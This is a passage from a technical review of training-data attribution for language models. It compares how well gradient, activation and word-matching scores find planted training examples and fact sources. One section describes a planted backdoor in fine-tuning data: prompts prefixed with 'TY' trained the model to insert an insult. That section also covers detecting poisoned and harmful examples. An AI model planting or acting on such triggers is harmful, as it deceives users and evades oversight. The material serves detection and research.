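STRIDE clearly beats the gradient scores here, but a correlation of 0.16 to 0.24 is still weak. Without a noise ceiling for these experiments, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the method.

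The operators are trained without any retrained models, although Dagli and colleagues describe them as fitted to the results of actual retraining. Each operator learns to predict its subset better, which resembles extra training on that subset more than the effect of leaving it out. The training also pushes the operators' effects to add up across examples, a property the LDS also assumes. The assumption of sparse influence could also fail, for instance when an answer rests on a general pattern learned from thousands of documents together.

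### Training on the query instead

A third approach reverses the test by training the finished model on the generated text and measuring how its loss on the training examples changes. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take ten steps that make the text more likely and, from the same starting point, ten that make it less likely. An example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two resulting models.

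This works because influence is symmetric to first order. If the steps move the weights by $\delta$ in one direction and $-\delta$ in the other, the difference in the loss on $z$ is

$$L(z, \hat\theta + \delta) - L(z, \hat\theta - \delta) \approx 2\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)\cdot\delta .$$

The movement $\delta$ is roughly the query's gradient, with each entry divided by an estimate of its curvature. The result is therefore close to a curvature-corrected Grad-Dot, measured by moving the model instead of computing a gradient for every example. Subtracting the two losses also cancels the second-order error that a single move in one direction would leave. After taking the absolute value, the score can no longer distinguish an example that supports the text from one that opposes it.

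Berdoz and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia abstracts and on books, then took one training step on each method's ten top-ranked passages. On Wikipedia, the probability of the generated text changed by an average of 78 per cent with their method and 57 per cent with BM25. With TrackStar it changed by 9 per cent, no more than with random passages. On the books, the average change was 355 per cent with their method, 103 with BM25, 56 with TrackStar and 50 with random passages. This version of the tail-patch test counts both rises and falls in probability, which suits a score that doesn't distinguish between them. They ran TrackStar without the mixed curvature that suppresses common templates. When they removed the top passages for four generated texts and retrained the model, removing the passages chosen by their method also raised the loss most.

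The method has to run the whole training corpus through the model twice for every query. It stores no gradients, so it avoids projection noise, but it can't reuse anything from one query for the next. Berdoz and colleagues consider this impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

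## Does the score find examples known to be responsible?

The correlations in the previous section measure how well a score predicts small changes in loss. An investigator usually wants to know only whether the documents behind a behaviour appear near the top of the list. To test this, researchers plant a small set of harmful or altered examples in clean fine-tuning data and check that the fine-tuned model shows a behaviour that a model trained on clean data lacks. They then use instances of that behaviour as queries and measure precision, the share of the highest-scoring examples that were planted.

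### Harmful answers, a trigger and two false facts

Li and colleagues used this test to compare RepT, which joins an activation to an activation gradient, with six methods based on weight gradients. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B with LoRA on four mixtures of data. Two contained the silver pairs and the harmful answers described earlier. A third contained 100 pairs that replace Canada with Korea, including one that gives Korea the telephone code +1.

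The fourth mixture contained a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on a behaviour. Li and colleagues took 5,000 ordinary examples, put "TY" in front of 250 of the prompts and inserted "You are stupid!" into their answers. The models trained on this mixture produced the planted behaviour on more than 99 per cent of test prompts that began with "TY", while models trained on clean data never produced it.

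The table gives the precision in the top ten for Llama 2 7B. The first row is the expected precision of a random ranking.

| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor | Silver as "Na" | Canada as Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Influence function | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.759 | 0.602 |
| TracIn | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.722 | 0.575 |
| TracIn (LN) | 0.635 | 0.124 | 0.688 | 0.655 |
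| LESS | 0.904 | 0.121 | 0.363 | 0.468 |
| LoGra | 0.206 | 0.035 | 0.337 | 0.234 |
| RepT | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.973 |

"LN" stands for layer normalisation, which Li and colleagues applied to each gradient vector before taking the dot product. In its standard form, layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the entries average close to zero, the resulting dot product is nearly proportional to the cosine similarity. On harmful answers, adding layer normalisation alone raised TracIn from below chance to 0.635.

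RepT's lead grows further down the list. Among the 250 highest-scoring examples for a harmful answer, LESS found about 60 of the 250 planted ones and RepT about 247. Results were similar on the other two models, although the gradient methods did somewhat better on Qwen, where LESS reached 0.242 in the top ten on the backdoor. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, RepT's precision in the top 100 for harmful answers was 0.985, compared with 0.380 for LESS.

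The figures for the gradient methods seem to depend on details of the set-up. For harmful answers on Llama 2 7B, LESS has a precision of 0.425 in the top 100 in the main results, but 0.851 in a separate comparison of running times. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The ranking of the gradient methods also changes between tasks. LESS far outperforms TracIn on harmful answers, but TracIn finds twice as many silver pairs as LESS. Answer length probably explains part of this, because TracIn's plain dot product favours short answers. The silver answers that Li and colleagues print are single sentences, while the harmful ones read like the start of long sets of instructions.

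The gradient methods score little better than chance on the backdoor. Li and colleagues attribute this to how similar the clean and poisoned examples are. A poisoned answer is an ordinary answer with three extra words, so most of its gradient comes from ordinary text. RepT avoids this problem by using only the last token of the prompt and the first token of the answer.

### What do the planted examples share?

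RepT's near-perfect precision shows that the planted examples lie close to the queries in its vector space, but doesn't explain why. Every backdoor query and every planted prompt begins with "TY", so a text search for "TY" would find all the planted examples without running the model. Searching the answers for "Na" would do much the same for silver. Li and colleagues did not include a word search such as BM25 in their comparison, so we can't tell how much harder the task is than recognising the shared feature.

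The researchers designed these experiments so that the examples that resemble the output are also the ones that caused it. A score that finds the similar examples therefore gets a perfect result, even if it measures nothing about training. In real data, the examples most like an output may be harmless, and documents that look quite different may have caused it.

In the paper on Traceprop, the tool that records gradients during training, Nautival compared gradient scores with alternatives that need less computation on two tests with known answers, and found no advantage for the gradient scores. One test used self-influence to find mislabelled examples. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Self-influence and gradient length had the same AUC, 0.7948, because self-influence under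 the dot product is the squared length of the gradient and so ranks the examples identically. Adding a curvature correction lowered the AUC to 0.7805, and ranking examples by their loss gave 0.7045.

In the other test, which used a planted backdoor, the cosine similarity of activations found the poisoned examples better than any gradient score. Nautival attributes this to the explicit trigger changing the activations more directly than the gradients. The paper gives no figures because the run failed one of its own checks, so the result is weak evidence by itself. But it agrees with Li and colleagues, who also found that gradient methods miss a backdoor that activations reveal. Li and colleagues treat this as a strength of RepT, whereas Nautival declines to use either test as evidence for Traceprop.

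### Adding harmless look-alikes

To separate resemblance from responsibility, a test can add examples that look like the planted ones but teach the opposite. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of several attribution tasks, plants fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones. A second version adds 66 to 121 conversations in which the assistant refuses a similar unsafe request.

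Each result is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as one works down the ranking until every planted example has appeared. A random ranking scores less than 0.01. On Llama 3.1 8B, RepSim, which compares only activations, scored 0.989 without the refusals and 0.585 with them. LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372. Wildguard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods ranked many of the refusals among the most influential examples for unsafe answers, although training on a refusal should make such answers less likely.

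The queries in this test were unsafe prompts and answers held back from the same collections as the planted examples. Jiao and colleagues also tried unsafe answers that a fine-tuned Pythia-1B had generated, which is what an investigator would normally have. With these queries, LESS fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one collection and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another, no better than a random ranking. The other gradient methods also failed. Jiao and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers give noisy gradients. The noise may arise because a model usually gives high probabilities to the tokens it generates, which leaves little gradient to compare.

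The planted conversations were also less responsible for the behaviour than in RepT's tests. On requests from JailbreakBench, one of the three collections, Llama 3.1 8B gave fully unsafe answers 56 per cent of the time after training on ordinary conversations alone, and 60 per cent after training on the mixture. Most of its unsafe answers to these requests therefore did not depend on the planted examples, so a method could have correctly ranked another example first and still been marked wrong on the benchmark.

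Gradient similarity can partly separate planted examples from clean ones even when the two look alike. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. The queries were harmful answers that models fine-tuned on the insecure code gave to questions unrelated to programming. Gradient similarity ranked the insecure code higher with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model (chance is 0.5).

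### The origin of fact tracing

For a fact, the responsible examples are presumably the ones that state it. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed testing whether attribution methods find these examples, a task they called fact tracing. They looked for facts that a pretrained model, mT5, did not know and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia sentences that state them. If the model then answered correctly, they counted those sentences as the source. Yu and colleagues later used the resulting dataset, FTRACE-TREx, for their retraining test.

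Scoring every sentence would have taken too much computation, so each query had a shortlist of candidates. Each shortlist contained every sentence that states the fact, the 100 best BM25 matches, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 chosen at random. A method that does badly on this shortlist would do no better on the full dataset, because the full dataset contains more wrong candidates.

BM25 reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.776, where 1 means that a supporting sentence always ranks first. Activation similarity reached 0.643, and TracIn with normalised gradients reached 0.486. TracIn improved to 0.624 when the gradients came from checkpoints saved during pretraining instead of fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that mT5, whose pretraining data included Wikipedia, had already partly learned many of the facts. If so, the model would have had little left to learn during fine-tuning,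 and the gradients from that stage would show little.

To remove that possibility, they invented 5,000 entities and 50,000 facts about them. They also varied the wording, so the same entity might appear as "entity-4" in one example and "IV-entity" in another. On these facts, TracIn's mean reciprocal rank was 1.00, activation similarity's was above 0.99 and BM25's was 0.88. On average, 99.5 per cent of TracIn's ten highest-ranked examples stated the fact, compared with 52 per cent of BM25's.

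BM25's advantage on real facts therefore depends on shared wording. *FASTTRACK* (2024), another study of fact tracing, supports this, since BM25's precision and recall on FTRACE-TREx both fell by a wide margin after a paraphrasing model reworded the queries. But the invented facts don't show that TracIn would outperform BM25 on ordinary text with varied wording, because they also removed the overlap with pretraining.

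### Facts in pretraining data

Chang and colleagues applied fact tracing to pretraining with TrackStar, their normalised and curvature-corrected gradient score. They used 5,415 facts and searched all the candidates instead of a shortlist. The next table compares TrackStar with BM25 and Gecko, neither of which uses the language model under investigation. Gecko is a separate model that turns texts into vectors for search. The tail-patch score measures the effect of one more training step, in percentage points.

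| Candidates | Method | Tail-patch score | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.90 | 0.365 | 0.496 |
| | Sentences labelled as stating the fact | 0.52 | – | – |
| | BM25 | 0.41 | 0.592 | 0.773 |
| | Gecko | 0.31 | 0.620 | 0.794 |
| 365 million web passages (C4) | TrackStar | 2.11 | 0.338 | 0.515 |
| | BM25 | 0.83 | 0.687 | 0.845 |
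| | Gecko | 0.54 | 0.636 | 0.826 |

BM25 and Gecko are much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but TrackStar is much better at finding texts that raise its probability. A training step on a labelled sentence raises the probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a sentence chosen by TrackStar. Yet for half of the facts, none of TrackStar's ten sentences states the fact. Some of this gap may come from the measure, because another step on a fact that the model already knows well has little effect.

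Text that states a fact and text that influences the model overlap more in larger models. Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, one billion and eight billion parameters, and TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank rose with model size and the amount of training. They infer that more capable models rely more on passages that state a fact. The rise could also mean that better models have gradients that distinguish facts more clearly, whatever the models learned from. Even for the largest model, the overlap is still far from complete, because the labelled sentences raised the probability much less than TrackStar's choices did.

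### How a passage can teach a fact it omits

A language model completes a factual sentence by giving one token a high probability in a particular context. Any training example that makes that token more likely in similar contexts helps the model complete the sentence, even if the example doesn't mention the sentence's subject.

Suppose a query asks for the native language of a Dutch poet, and its activation is (1, 1, 1), with one entry for questions about language, one for Dutch-sounding names and one for this particular poet. A passage about the language of another Dutch writer has the activation (1, 1, 0), and a passage saying that the poet wrote in Dutch has (0, 1, 1). Both have a dot product of 2 with the query. If the model gives "Dutch" a probability of 0.5 in the first passage and 0.9 in the second, the entry for "Dutch" in the output gradient is five times as large for the first.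 Based on that entry alone, a training step on the passage about the other writer raises the probability of the right answer five times as much as a step on the passage about the poet.

Among the TrackStar results that did not state the fact, Chang and colleagues found that the largest group contained part of the answer or of the subject's name. For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, nearly 40 per cent of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40 per cent matched at least one of the names in it. One query concerned Alemayehu Shumye, who died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. A model with no information about Shumye could still predict the city from the link between the name Alemayehu and Ethiopia.

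Other passages supply one step of an inference. For a query about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. Park and colleagues give a similar example, in which one text places the largest pyramid in Giza and another places Giza in Egypt. Together the texts show which country the pyramid is in, but FTRACE-TREx would label neither as a source. Park and colleagues also suggest that a model could learn to call a person from Korea "Korean" from a sentence that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian".

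Some results are errors. For the claim that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics. The results also included fewer passages stating the fact when the fact occurs more than 10,000 times, perhaps because the model learned these facts early and their gradients are small at the final checkpoint.

These patterns are useful when the model is wrong. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers and found at least one supporting passage for 28.5 per cent of them. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. Most of the other passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing from associations. Searching only for documents that contain the false statement would often find nothing, even though the training data had made the guess likely.

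Retraining gives further evidence that the examples stating a fact are not necessarily the ones that teach it to a model. When Park and colleagues removed the examples that TRAK ranked highest for 50 facts in FTRACE-TREx and fine-tuned again, accuracy on those facts fell by 34 per cent. Removing BM25's choices instead lowered it by 10 per cent, and removing all the examples labelled as stating the facts lowered it by 12 per cent. Yu and colleagues did not find such a large effect for TRAK in the similar experiment described earlier, where removing the examples chosen by its published version lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points. Both groups found that removing the labelled examples had little effect.

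### The best method changes with the task

Jiao and colleagues ran the same methods on several tasks, which shows how far success on one carries over to another. For one task, they altered facts in the training data so that the right sources would share fewer words with the query. In one altered example, Caciocavallo cheese comes from Canada instead of Italy, and one query is the model's false claim that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The example never mentions Ferrero, but training on it can lead the model to replace Italy with Canada.

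The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The columns for unsafe conversations show the area under the precision-recall curve, and those for facts show recall in the top 50.

| Method | Unsafe conversations | Unsafe conversations, with refusals added | Altered facts | FTRACE-TREx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | – | 0.313 | 0.866 |
| RepSim | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.013 |
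| Grad-Cos | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 | 0.257 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 | 0.036 |

BM25 does much better than the other methods on FTRACE-TREx but finds only half as many of the altered facts as RepSim or Grad-Cos. LESS beats Grad-Cos on unsafe conversations before Jiao and colleagues add the refusals, but does worse afterward. The only consistent result is that the cosine beats the dot product. RepSim also does well in all four columns, but it failed almost completely on Yu and colleagues' benchmark of invented facts, where distractors ended in nearly the same words as the query.

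Even with the altered facts, the planted examples have the same short answer as the query, so a method could find many of them just by matching the word "Canada". Akyürek and colleagues checked for this with a baseline that gives the same score to every example with the right answer. On the real facts, this baseline reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.145. Jiao and colleagues report no such baseline.

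A method that finds planted examples also may not choose useful training data. In another DATE-LM task, each method selected 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to train Llama 3.1 8B for a particular test. Grad-Cos did slightly worse than the average of three random selections on all three tests, scoring 58.4 against 60.2 on a general knowledge test. A version of RepSim that averages the activations of all tokens scored 62.4 on the same test. The random selections differed from each other by up to 1.5 points, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

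Schoenegger and Roth took random pairs of training documents and tested whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. They conclude that methods may perform alike in practice because they agree on such comparisons, even when their rankings of the whole dataset differ. This kind of agreement is enough for methods to perform alike on a planted-example test, which checks only whether planted documents rank above clean ones and ignores the order within each group.

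The order in which a method ranks examples can matter a great deal. On the altered facts, RepSim and Grad-Cos had almost the same recall on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.625 and 0.626. Jiao and colleagues then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered answer and retrained the model. It still gave the false answer to 20 per cent of the queries when they used RepSim's ranking, but to only 1 per cent when they used Grad-Cos's. With LESS, which had a lower recall, the figure was 23 per cent. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain, because they averaged over repeated runs of each retrained model, which does not remove the randomness of training.

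## Does a high score reflect content or form?

Planted examples usually resemble the query in both meaning and form. The pairs that give "Na" as the symbol for silver contain the same claim as the model's wrong answer, in the same kind of short sentence, so a method that ranks them first could be responding to either the claim or the sentence form. If someone uses a ranking to explain why a model gave dangerous advice in a numbered list, the top examples may be the ones the model learned the advice from, or they may just be other numbered lists.

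Xia and colleagues believe that gradient similarity reflects skills and meaning. They say that LESS, their method for choosing fine-tuning data, "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples that need the same reasoning as the target task. Studies of pretraining data offer some support. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites Grosse and colleagues and a later study by Ruis and colleagues (2025) for the finding that influential documents can relate to a model's text in increasingly abstract ways. Ruis and colleagues concluded that when models reason, they draw on procedural knowledge from pretraining text that shows how to carry out a kind of task.

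*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), however, cites the same work by Grosse and colleagues as showing that surface features affect the scores more than meaning does. This reading and the finding of more abstract links can both be accurate, because those links appeared in larger models. Facts seem harder to trace than procedures. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues tested models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

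### The same questions in different formats

Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether a high score reflects content or form, because task and format are correlated in them. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, are often multiple choice, so a score that matches knowledge and one that matches multiple-choice answers would rank the same examples highest. Kim and colleagues separated task from format by rewriting the same questions in several answer formats.

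The experiment used five benchmarks, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting a program's output. Each benchmark appeared in seven answer formats: True/False, Yes/No, four sets of option labels (A–D, 1–4, W–Z and a–d) and JSON, a notation for structured data. For example, the answer to a question about the capital of France might be "True", "B" or `{"answer": "Paris"}`. This produced 35 datasets, and any two of them share a task, a format or neither.

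Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone for 64 examples from each dataset. They left out the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back, so that two datasets couldn't match just because their answers contained the same tokens. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all 4,096 pairs of one example from each.

These averages need a correction, because the gradients of single examples are noisy and some datasets are noisier than others. Kim and colleagues model each gradient in dataset $A$, scaled to length 1, as a direction $\mu_A$ that the whole dataset shares plus independent noise $\eta$:

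$$g = \sqrt{c_A}\,\mu_A + \sqrt{1-c_A}\;\eta.$$

Two different examples from $A$ then have an expected cosine of $c_A$, which anyone can measure. For one example from $A$ and one from $B$, the noise cancels on average and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(g_A, g_B)] = \sqrt{c_A c_B}\,\cos(\mu_A, \mu_B).$$

Dividing the measured average by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$ therefore gives the cosine between the two shared directions. For instance, if the cosines within the datasets are 0.25 and 0.16, the divisor is 0.2, and a measured average of 0.08 becomes 0.4.

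Kim and colleagues group the answer formats into three classes: judgements (True/False and Yes/No), option labels, and JSON. Across eight models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, the corrected cosine was near 0.4 for datasets with different tasks but the same class of format, and near 0 for datasets with the same task but different classes. Datasets that shared neither averaged −0.001 and never exceeded 0.03, so sharing only a task was indistinguishable from sharing neither. Sharing a format also gave a higher cosine than sharing a task at ten checkpoints from OLMo's pretraining, at ten from Pythia's, and after each later stage of OLMo's training.

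This is strong evidence against reading gradient similarity as a measure of shared skill, but the design makes an effect of content hard to detect. In six of the seven formats, the answer is just a label, and the loss covers only the answer. The gradient for "B" therefore describes how to make that letter more likely, and the word "Paris" is not part of the target.

Averaging over all pairs also hides links between individual questions. When Kim and colleagues compare one benchmark in two formats, at most one pair in 64 contains the same question in both formats. Even a high cosine for those pairs would barely change the average, yet they are the kind of match an investigator needs to find when tracing a single fact.

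Content may also affect the score. Datasets with the same class of answer have a corrected cosine of 0.4, well below the 1 that a dataset has with itself by construction. Something other than the class of answer therefore separates them, and the task is an obvious candidate.

### What LESS selects

Kim and colleagues also examined the data that LESS had chosen. Xia and colleagues released their selections for three target benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), BBH (hard reasoning tasks with worked solutions) and TyDiQA (questions about passages in nine languages). Each selection contains 13,533 examples, 5 per cent of a pool that includes no data from the targets. Kim and colleagues used a set of rules to sort the examples by answer format. The rules agreed with labels assigned by hand for 27 of 30 examples. Each target's own format was over-represented in the selection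 for that target.

| Target | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Share of the selection ÷ share of the pool | Implied share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 | 3% |
| BBH | Worked reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 | 8% |
| TyDiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 | 48% |

The factor of 3.7 for MMLU is the largest, but letter answers were so rare in the pool that they still made up only about 3 per cent of what LESS selected. Long answers made up about 14 per cent, a fifth of their share of the pool. Most of the remainder must have been short answers and yes-or-no answers. These are brief like letter answers but differ in form, so length may explain as much of the MMLU selection as the multiple-choice format does.

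The BBH figure depends on how the examples are labelled. The rules classified only 6 per cent of one source as worked reasoning, although the source consists of such examples. If the whole source is counted as worked reasoning, the factor falls from 2.4 to 1.7, and this format makes up nearly two-thirds of the selection.

The way LESS builds its queries probably adds to the effect. It averages the gradients of the few examples available for each part of a benchmark, such as the five for each MMLU subject, and then compares the average with the pool. Averaging strengthens whatever the examples have in common, which for five law questions includes both the subject and the format of answering with a letter. In the noise model above, if $c_A$ is 0.2, a single gradient has a cosine of 0.45 with the shared direction, while the average of five has a cosine of 0.75.

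### When matching the format is the right answer

A preference for the target's format is not necessarily a mistake, since Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on examples in the right format often improves benchmark scores. They do not dispute the gains that Xia and colleagues measured, but they reject the view that the method selects examples for their meaning.

The loss on a letter answer shows how this can happen. If the right option is B, its log probability has two parts:

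$$\log p(\text{B}) = \log p(\text{any option letter}) + \log p(\text{B} \mid \text{an option letter}).$$

The probability of the correct answer to a multiple-choice law question is the probability of answering with a letter, which depends on the format, times the correct letter's share of that probability, which depends on knowing the answer. Suppose the correct answer is B, and a model gives all four letters together a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.08. If the model learns to always answer with a letter and nothing else changes, B's probability rises to 0.4. If it instead learns enough law to double B's share among the letters, B's probability rises only to 0.16. A multiple-choice question about chemistry could teach the format, so a score that estimates the effect on the loss could correctly rank it above a law textbook.

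This explanation works best for a model that hasn't yet learned the format. Instruction-tuned models generally answer with a letter when the prompt offers lettered options, yet Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in them. This may be because multiple-choice answers in every subject require the same step, matching an option to its label. That step is itself a kind of skill, so form and skill are hard to separate.

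Similarity scores can mislead an investigator when the training examples that caused an error differ in format from the output. If a model learned from encyclopaedia articles that the symbol for silver is "Na" and repeated the error in a multiple-choice test, the ranking could favour harmless multiple-choice questions over the articles. The scores might correctly predict how another training step would change the probability of the answer letter without identifying the source of the false belief.

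### Tracing grammar in pretraining data

Kim and colleagues studied fine-tuning examples, where the loss covers only a short answer. In pretraining, a document's gradient includes every token, so their result may not carry over. Sindlinger and colleagues tested pretraining data directly by removing a property from the corpus and checking whether the model still learned it.

One study trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four points of English grammar, the researchers used a parser to find the sentences that display it, then trained a second model without them. Each query was a correct sentence paired with a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept a pair only if the full model gave the correct sentence a higher probability and the second model didn't. For those queries,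 the removed sentences as a group had caused the full model to favor the correct sentence.

They then ranked five million sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. If $s^+$ is the correct sentence and $s^-$ the incorrect one, the score of a training sentence $z$ is

$$\Delta(z) = \text{score}(z, s^+) - \text{score}(z, s^-).$$

Subtracting removes much of what the two sentences share, including length, topic and style, which makes the test unusually favourable to content.

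For the largest model, the table gives its accuracy and each method's precision in the top ten. K-FAC is EK-FAC without its final correction to the curvature, Grad-Cos uses compressed gradients, and this version of TrackStar lacks the optimiser correction.

| Property, with an example | Accuracy with and without the sentences | Grad-Cos | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98%, 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
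| Negative polarity: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86%, 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Question word order: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59%, 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75%, 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC was best on all four. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influence functions find relevant sentences overall, though results vary widely between properties. Some figures are also based on few queries. The figure for negative polarity uses 33 pairs. With a different rule for deciding what a model has learned, only 8 pairs remain and K-FAC's precision falls to 28 per cent.

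BM25 found sentences with reflexives perfectly and equalled K-FAC on question word order. It did so well on reflexives because the two sentences in a pair differ by one word, so the subtraction leaves little except "himself", and a search for "himself" finds reflexives. Testing a property that a single word identifies can't show whether a method detects more than words.

A better test of abstraction is whether the retrieved sentences show the property with a different key word from the query's. About 30 per cent of K-FAC's correct results for negative polarity did, as when a query with "at all" retrieved a sentence with "anymore". The share was 11 per cent for quantifiers after "there". It averaged less than 3 per cent for reflexives and question word order, so nearly all the correct results for those two properties repeated the query's key word.

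Most of the sentences that lacked the property were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it links "boy" with a masculine pronoun, which could help a model choose "himself". As the training budget grew, the results for reflexives included more of these indirect cues and fewer actual reflexives. Sindlinger and colleagues see this as consistent with more abstract influence at larger scale. However, the model with the largest budget was also a larger network, and the set of usable queries differed between models. The researchers also didn't remove the indirect cues and retrain, so we don't know how much the model learned from those sentences.

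They also compared precision for queries that depended on the removed sentences with precision for queries that didn't. If the scores reflect learning, precision should be clearly higher for the first group. It was nearly always higher, but only slightly for reflexives and question word order. For those properties, much of the ranking would be the same whether or not the model had learned anything from the top-ranked sentences, as one would expect if the scores measure resemblance.

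An investigator often has only the model's text, with no incorrect version to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for quantifiers and question word order but much worse ones for reflexives and negative polarity. Subtraction is worth using where a natural alternative exists. For the silver error, one could subtract each example's score for the answer "Ag" from its score for "Na", which would remove much of the score an example gets for being a short answer about an element.

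### Facts, names and fragments

Facts were harder to isolate than grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and also sentences with only one of the names if that name was uncommon. For a model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The model could apparently still infer most of its correct answers from other text. Only 261 facts were learned with the sentences but not without them.

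Even for facts like these, precision in the top ten never exceeded 26 per cent on Wikipedia or 35 per cent on the general corpus. For K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19 per cent of the top results contained both names and 66 per cent contained only one. A sentence with only one name counts as a miss in the precision figures, although some of these sentences were among those removed and may have helped the model learn the fact.

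Another 2 to 13 per cent of the results expressed the relation but contained neither name, such as a sentence about the capital of another place. These could teach a model what kind of answer to give. A further 22 per cent, overlapping with the other groups, were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high scores to the scaling of gradients to unit length. A fragment contains little besides the name, so after scaling, the name accounts for most of its gradient. Cosine similarity therefore favoured fragments, even though they could hardly have taught the model a fact.

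### How far do the methods agree?

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods and found little agreement between families that use different information (gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words). If a high score reflected the content that caused an output, these families should give high scores to similar examples. The pattern hardly changed from one model to another, so it seems to come from the methods themselves.

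Even methods in the same family can produce conflicting rankings. Plain gradient scores and scores corrected for curvature had almost no rank correlation on average, but the plain scores could often be used to predict which of two documents the corrected score would rank higher. Two rankings with a correlation of zero should agree on only half of all pairs. The predictions may have done better because Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate predictor for each query, which can learn that one ranking reverses the other. If the rankings agree for half of the queries and are reversed for the rest, the correlations average to zero while every query remains predictable. In that case, switching methods could move some documents from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

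To see what the methods were matching, Schoenegger and Roth read 60 sets of nearest neighbours. In one comparison of gradients with BM25 on programming tasks, the neighbours all had the same layout, a block of code with no introduction, and only one helped with the problem in the query. For mathematics, gradients grouped examples that broke a problem into similar steps, which is partly form and partly method. Gradients, activations and text embeddings also tended to put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements about the model's knowledge cut-off date. The topics differ, but in both cases the model explains why it can't provide something.

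Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could exploit this disagreement by picking whichever method supports their claim. A developer who wanted to deny that a set of books shaped an answer could compute 12 rankings and publish the one with none of them near the top. A ranking is more convincing if the investigator chose the method before seeing any results, or also reports the results from the other families of methods.

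### Choosing a layer that is less sensitive to wording

Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, tried to make the scores less sensitive to form. To measure the problem, they first wrote five versions of each set of target examples, with the same content but small changes in wording or layout. They used each version to select 5 per cent of a pool of instruction data, and calculated overlap as the number of examples two selections shared divided by the number that appeared in either. With Llama 2 7B, LESS's selections overlapped by 48 per cent on average, which means two selections shared roughly two-thirds of their examples. On a set of school mathematics problems with Qwen3 4B, the overlap was only 13 per cent, so they shared fewer than a quarter.

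Their method, CIGA (content-invariant gradient attribution), uses the gradient of a single layer. To choose it, they compute each layer's gradients for all the versions, corrected for the Adam optimiser. They then score layer $l$ by

$$S_l = \hat\mu_l - \alpha\,\hat\sigma_l,$$

where $\hat\mu_l$ is the average length of the layer's gradients and $\hat\sigma_l$ is how much they vary between versions of the same example, both standardised across layers. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.7, determines how heavily instability counts. The best layers were always near the middle, from 12 to 16 of 32 in Llama 2 and from 18 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3. CIGA then combines the ranking by gradient cosine in that layer with a ranking by text similarity, which comes from a separate embedding model.

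| Model and target | LESS | TracIn | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, average of five benchmarks | 48% | 49% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 23% | 28% | 49% |
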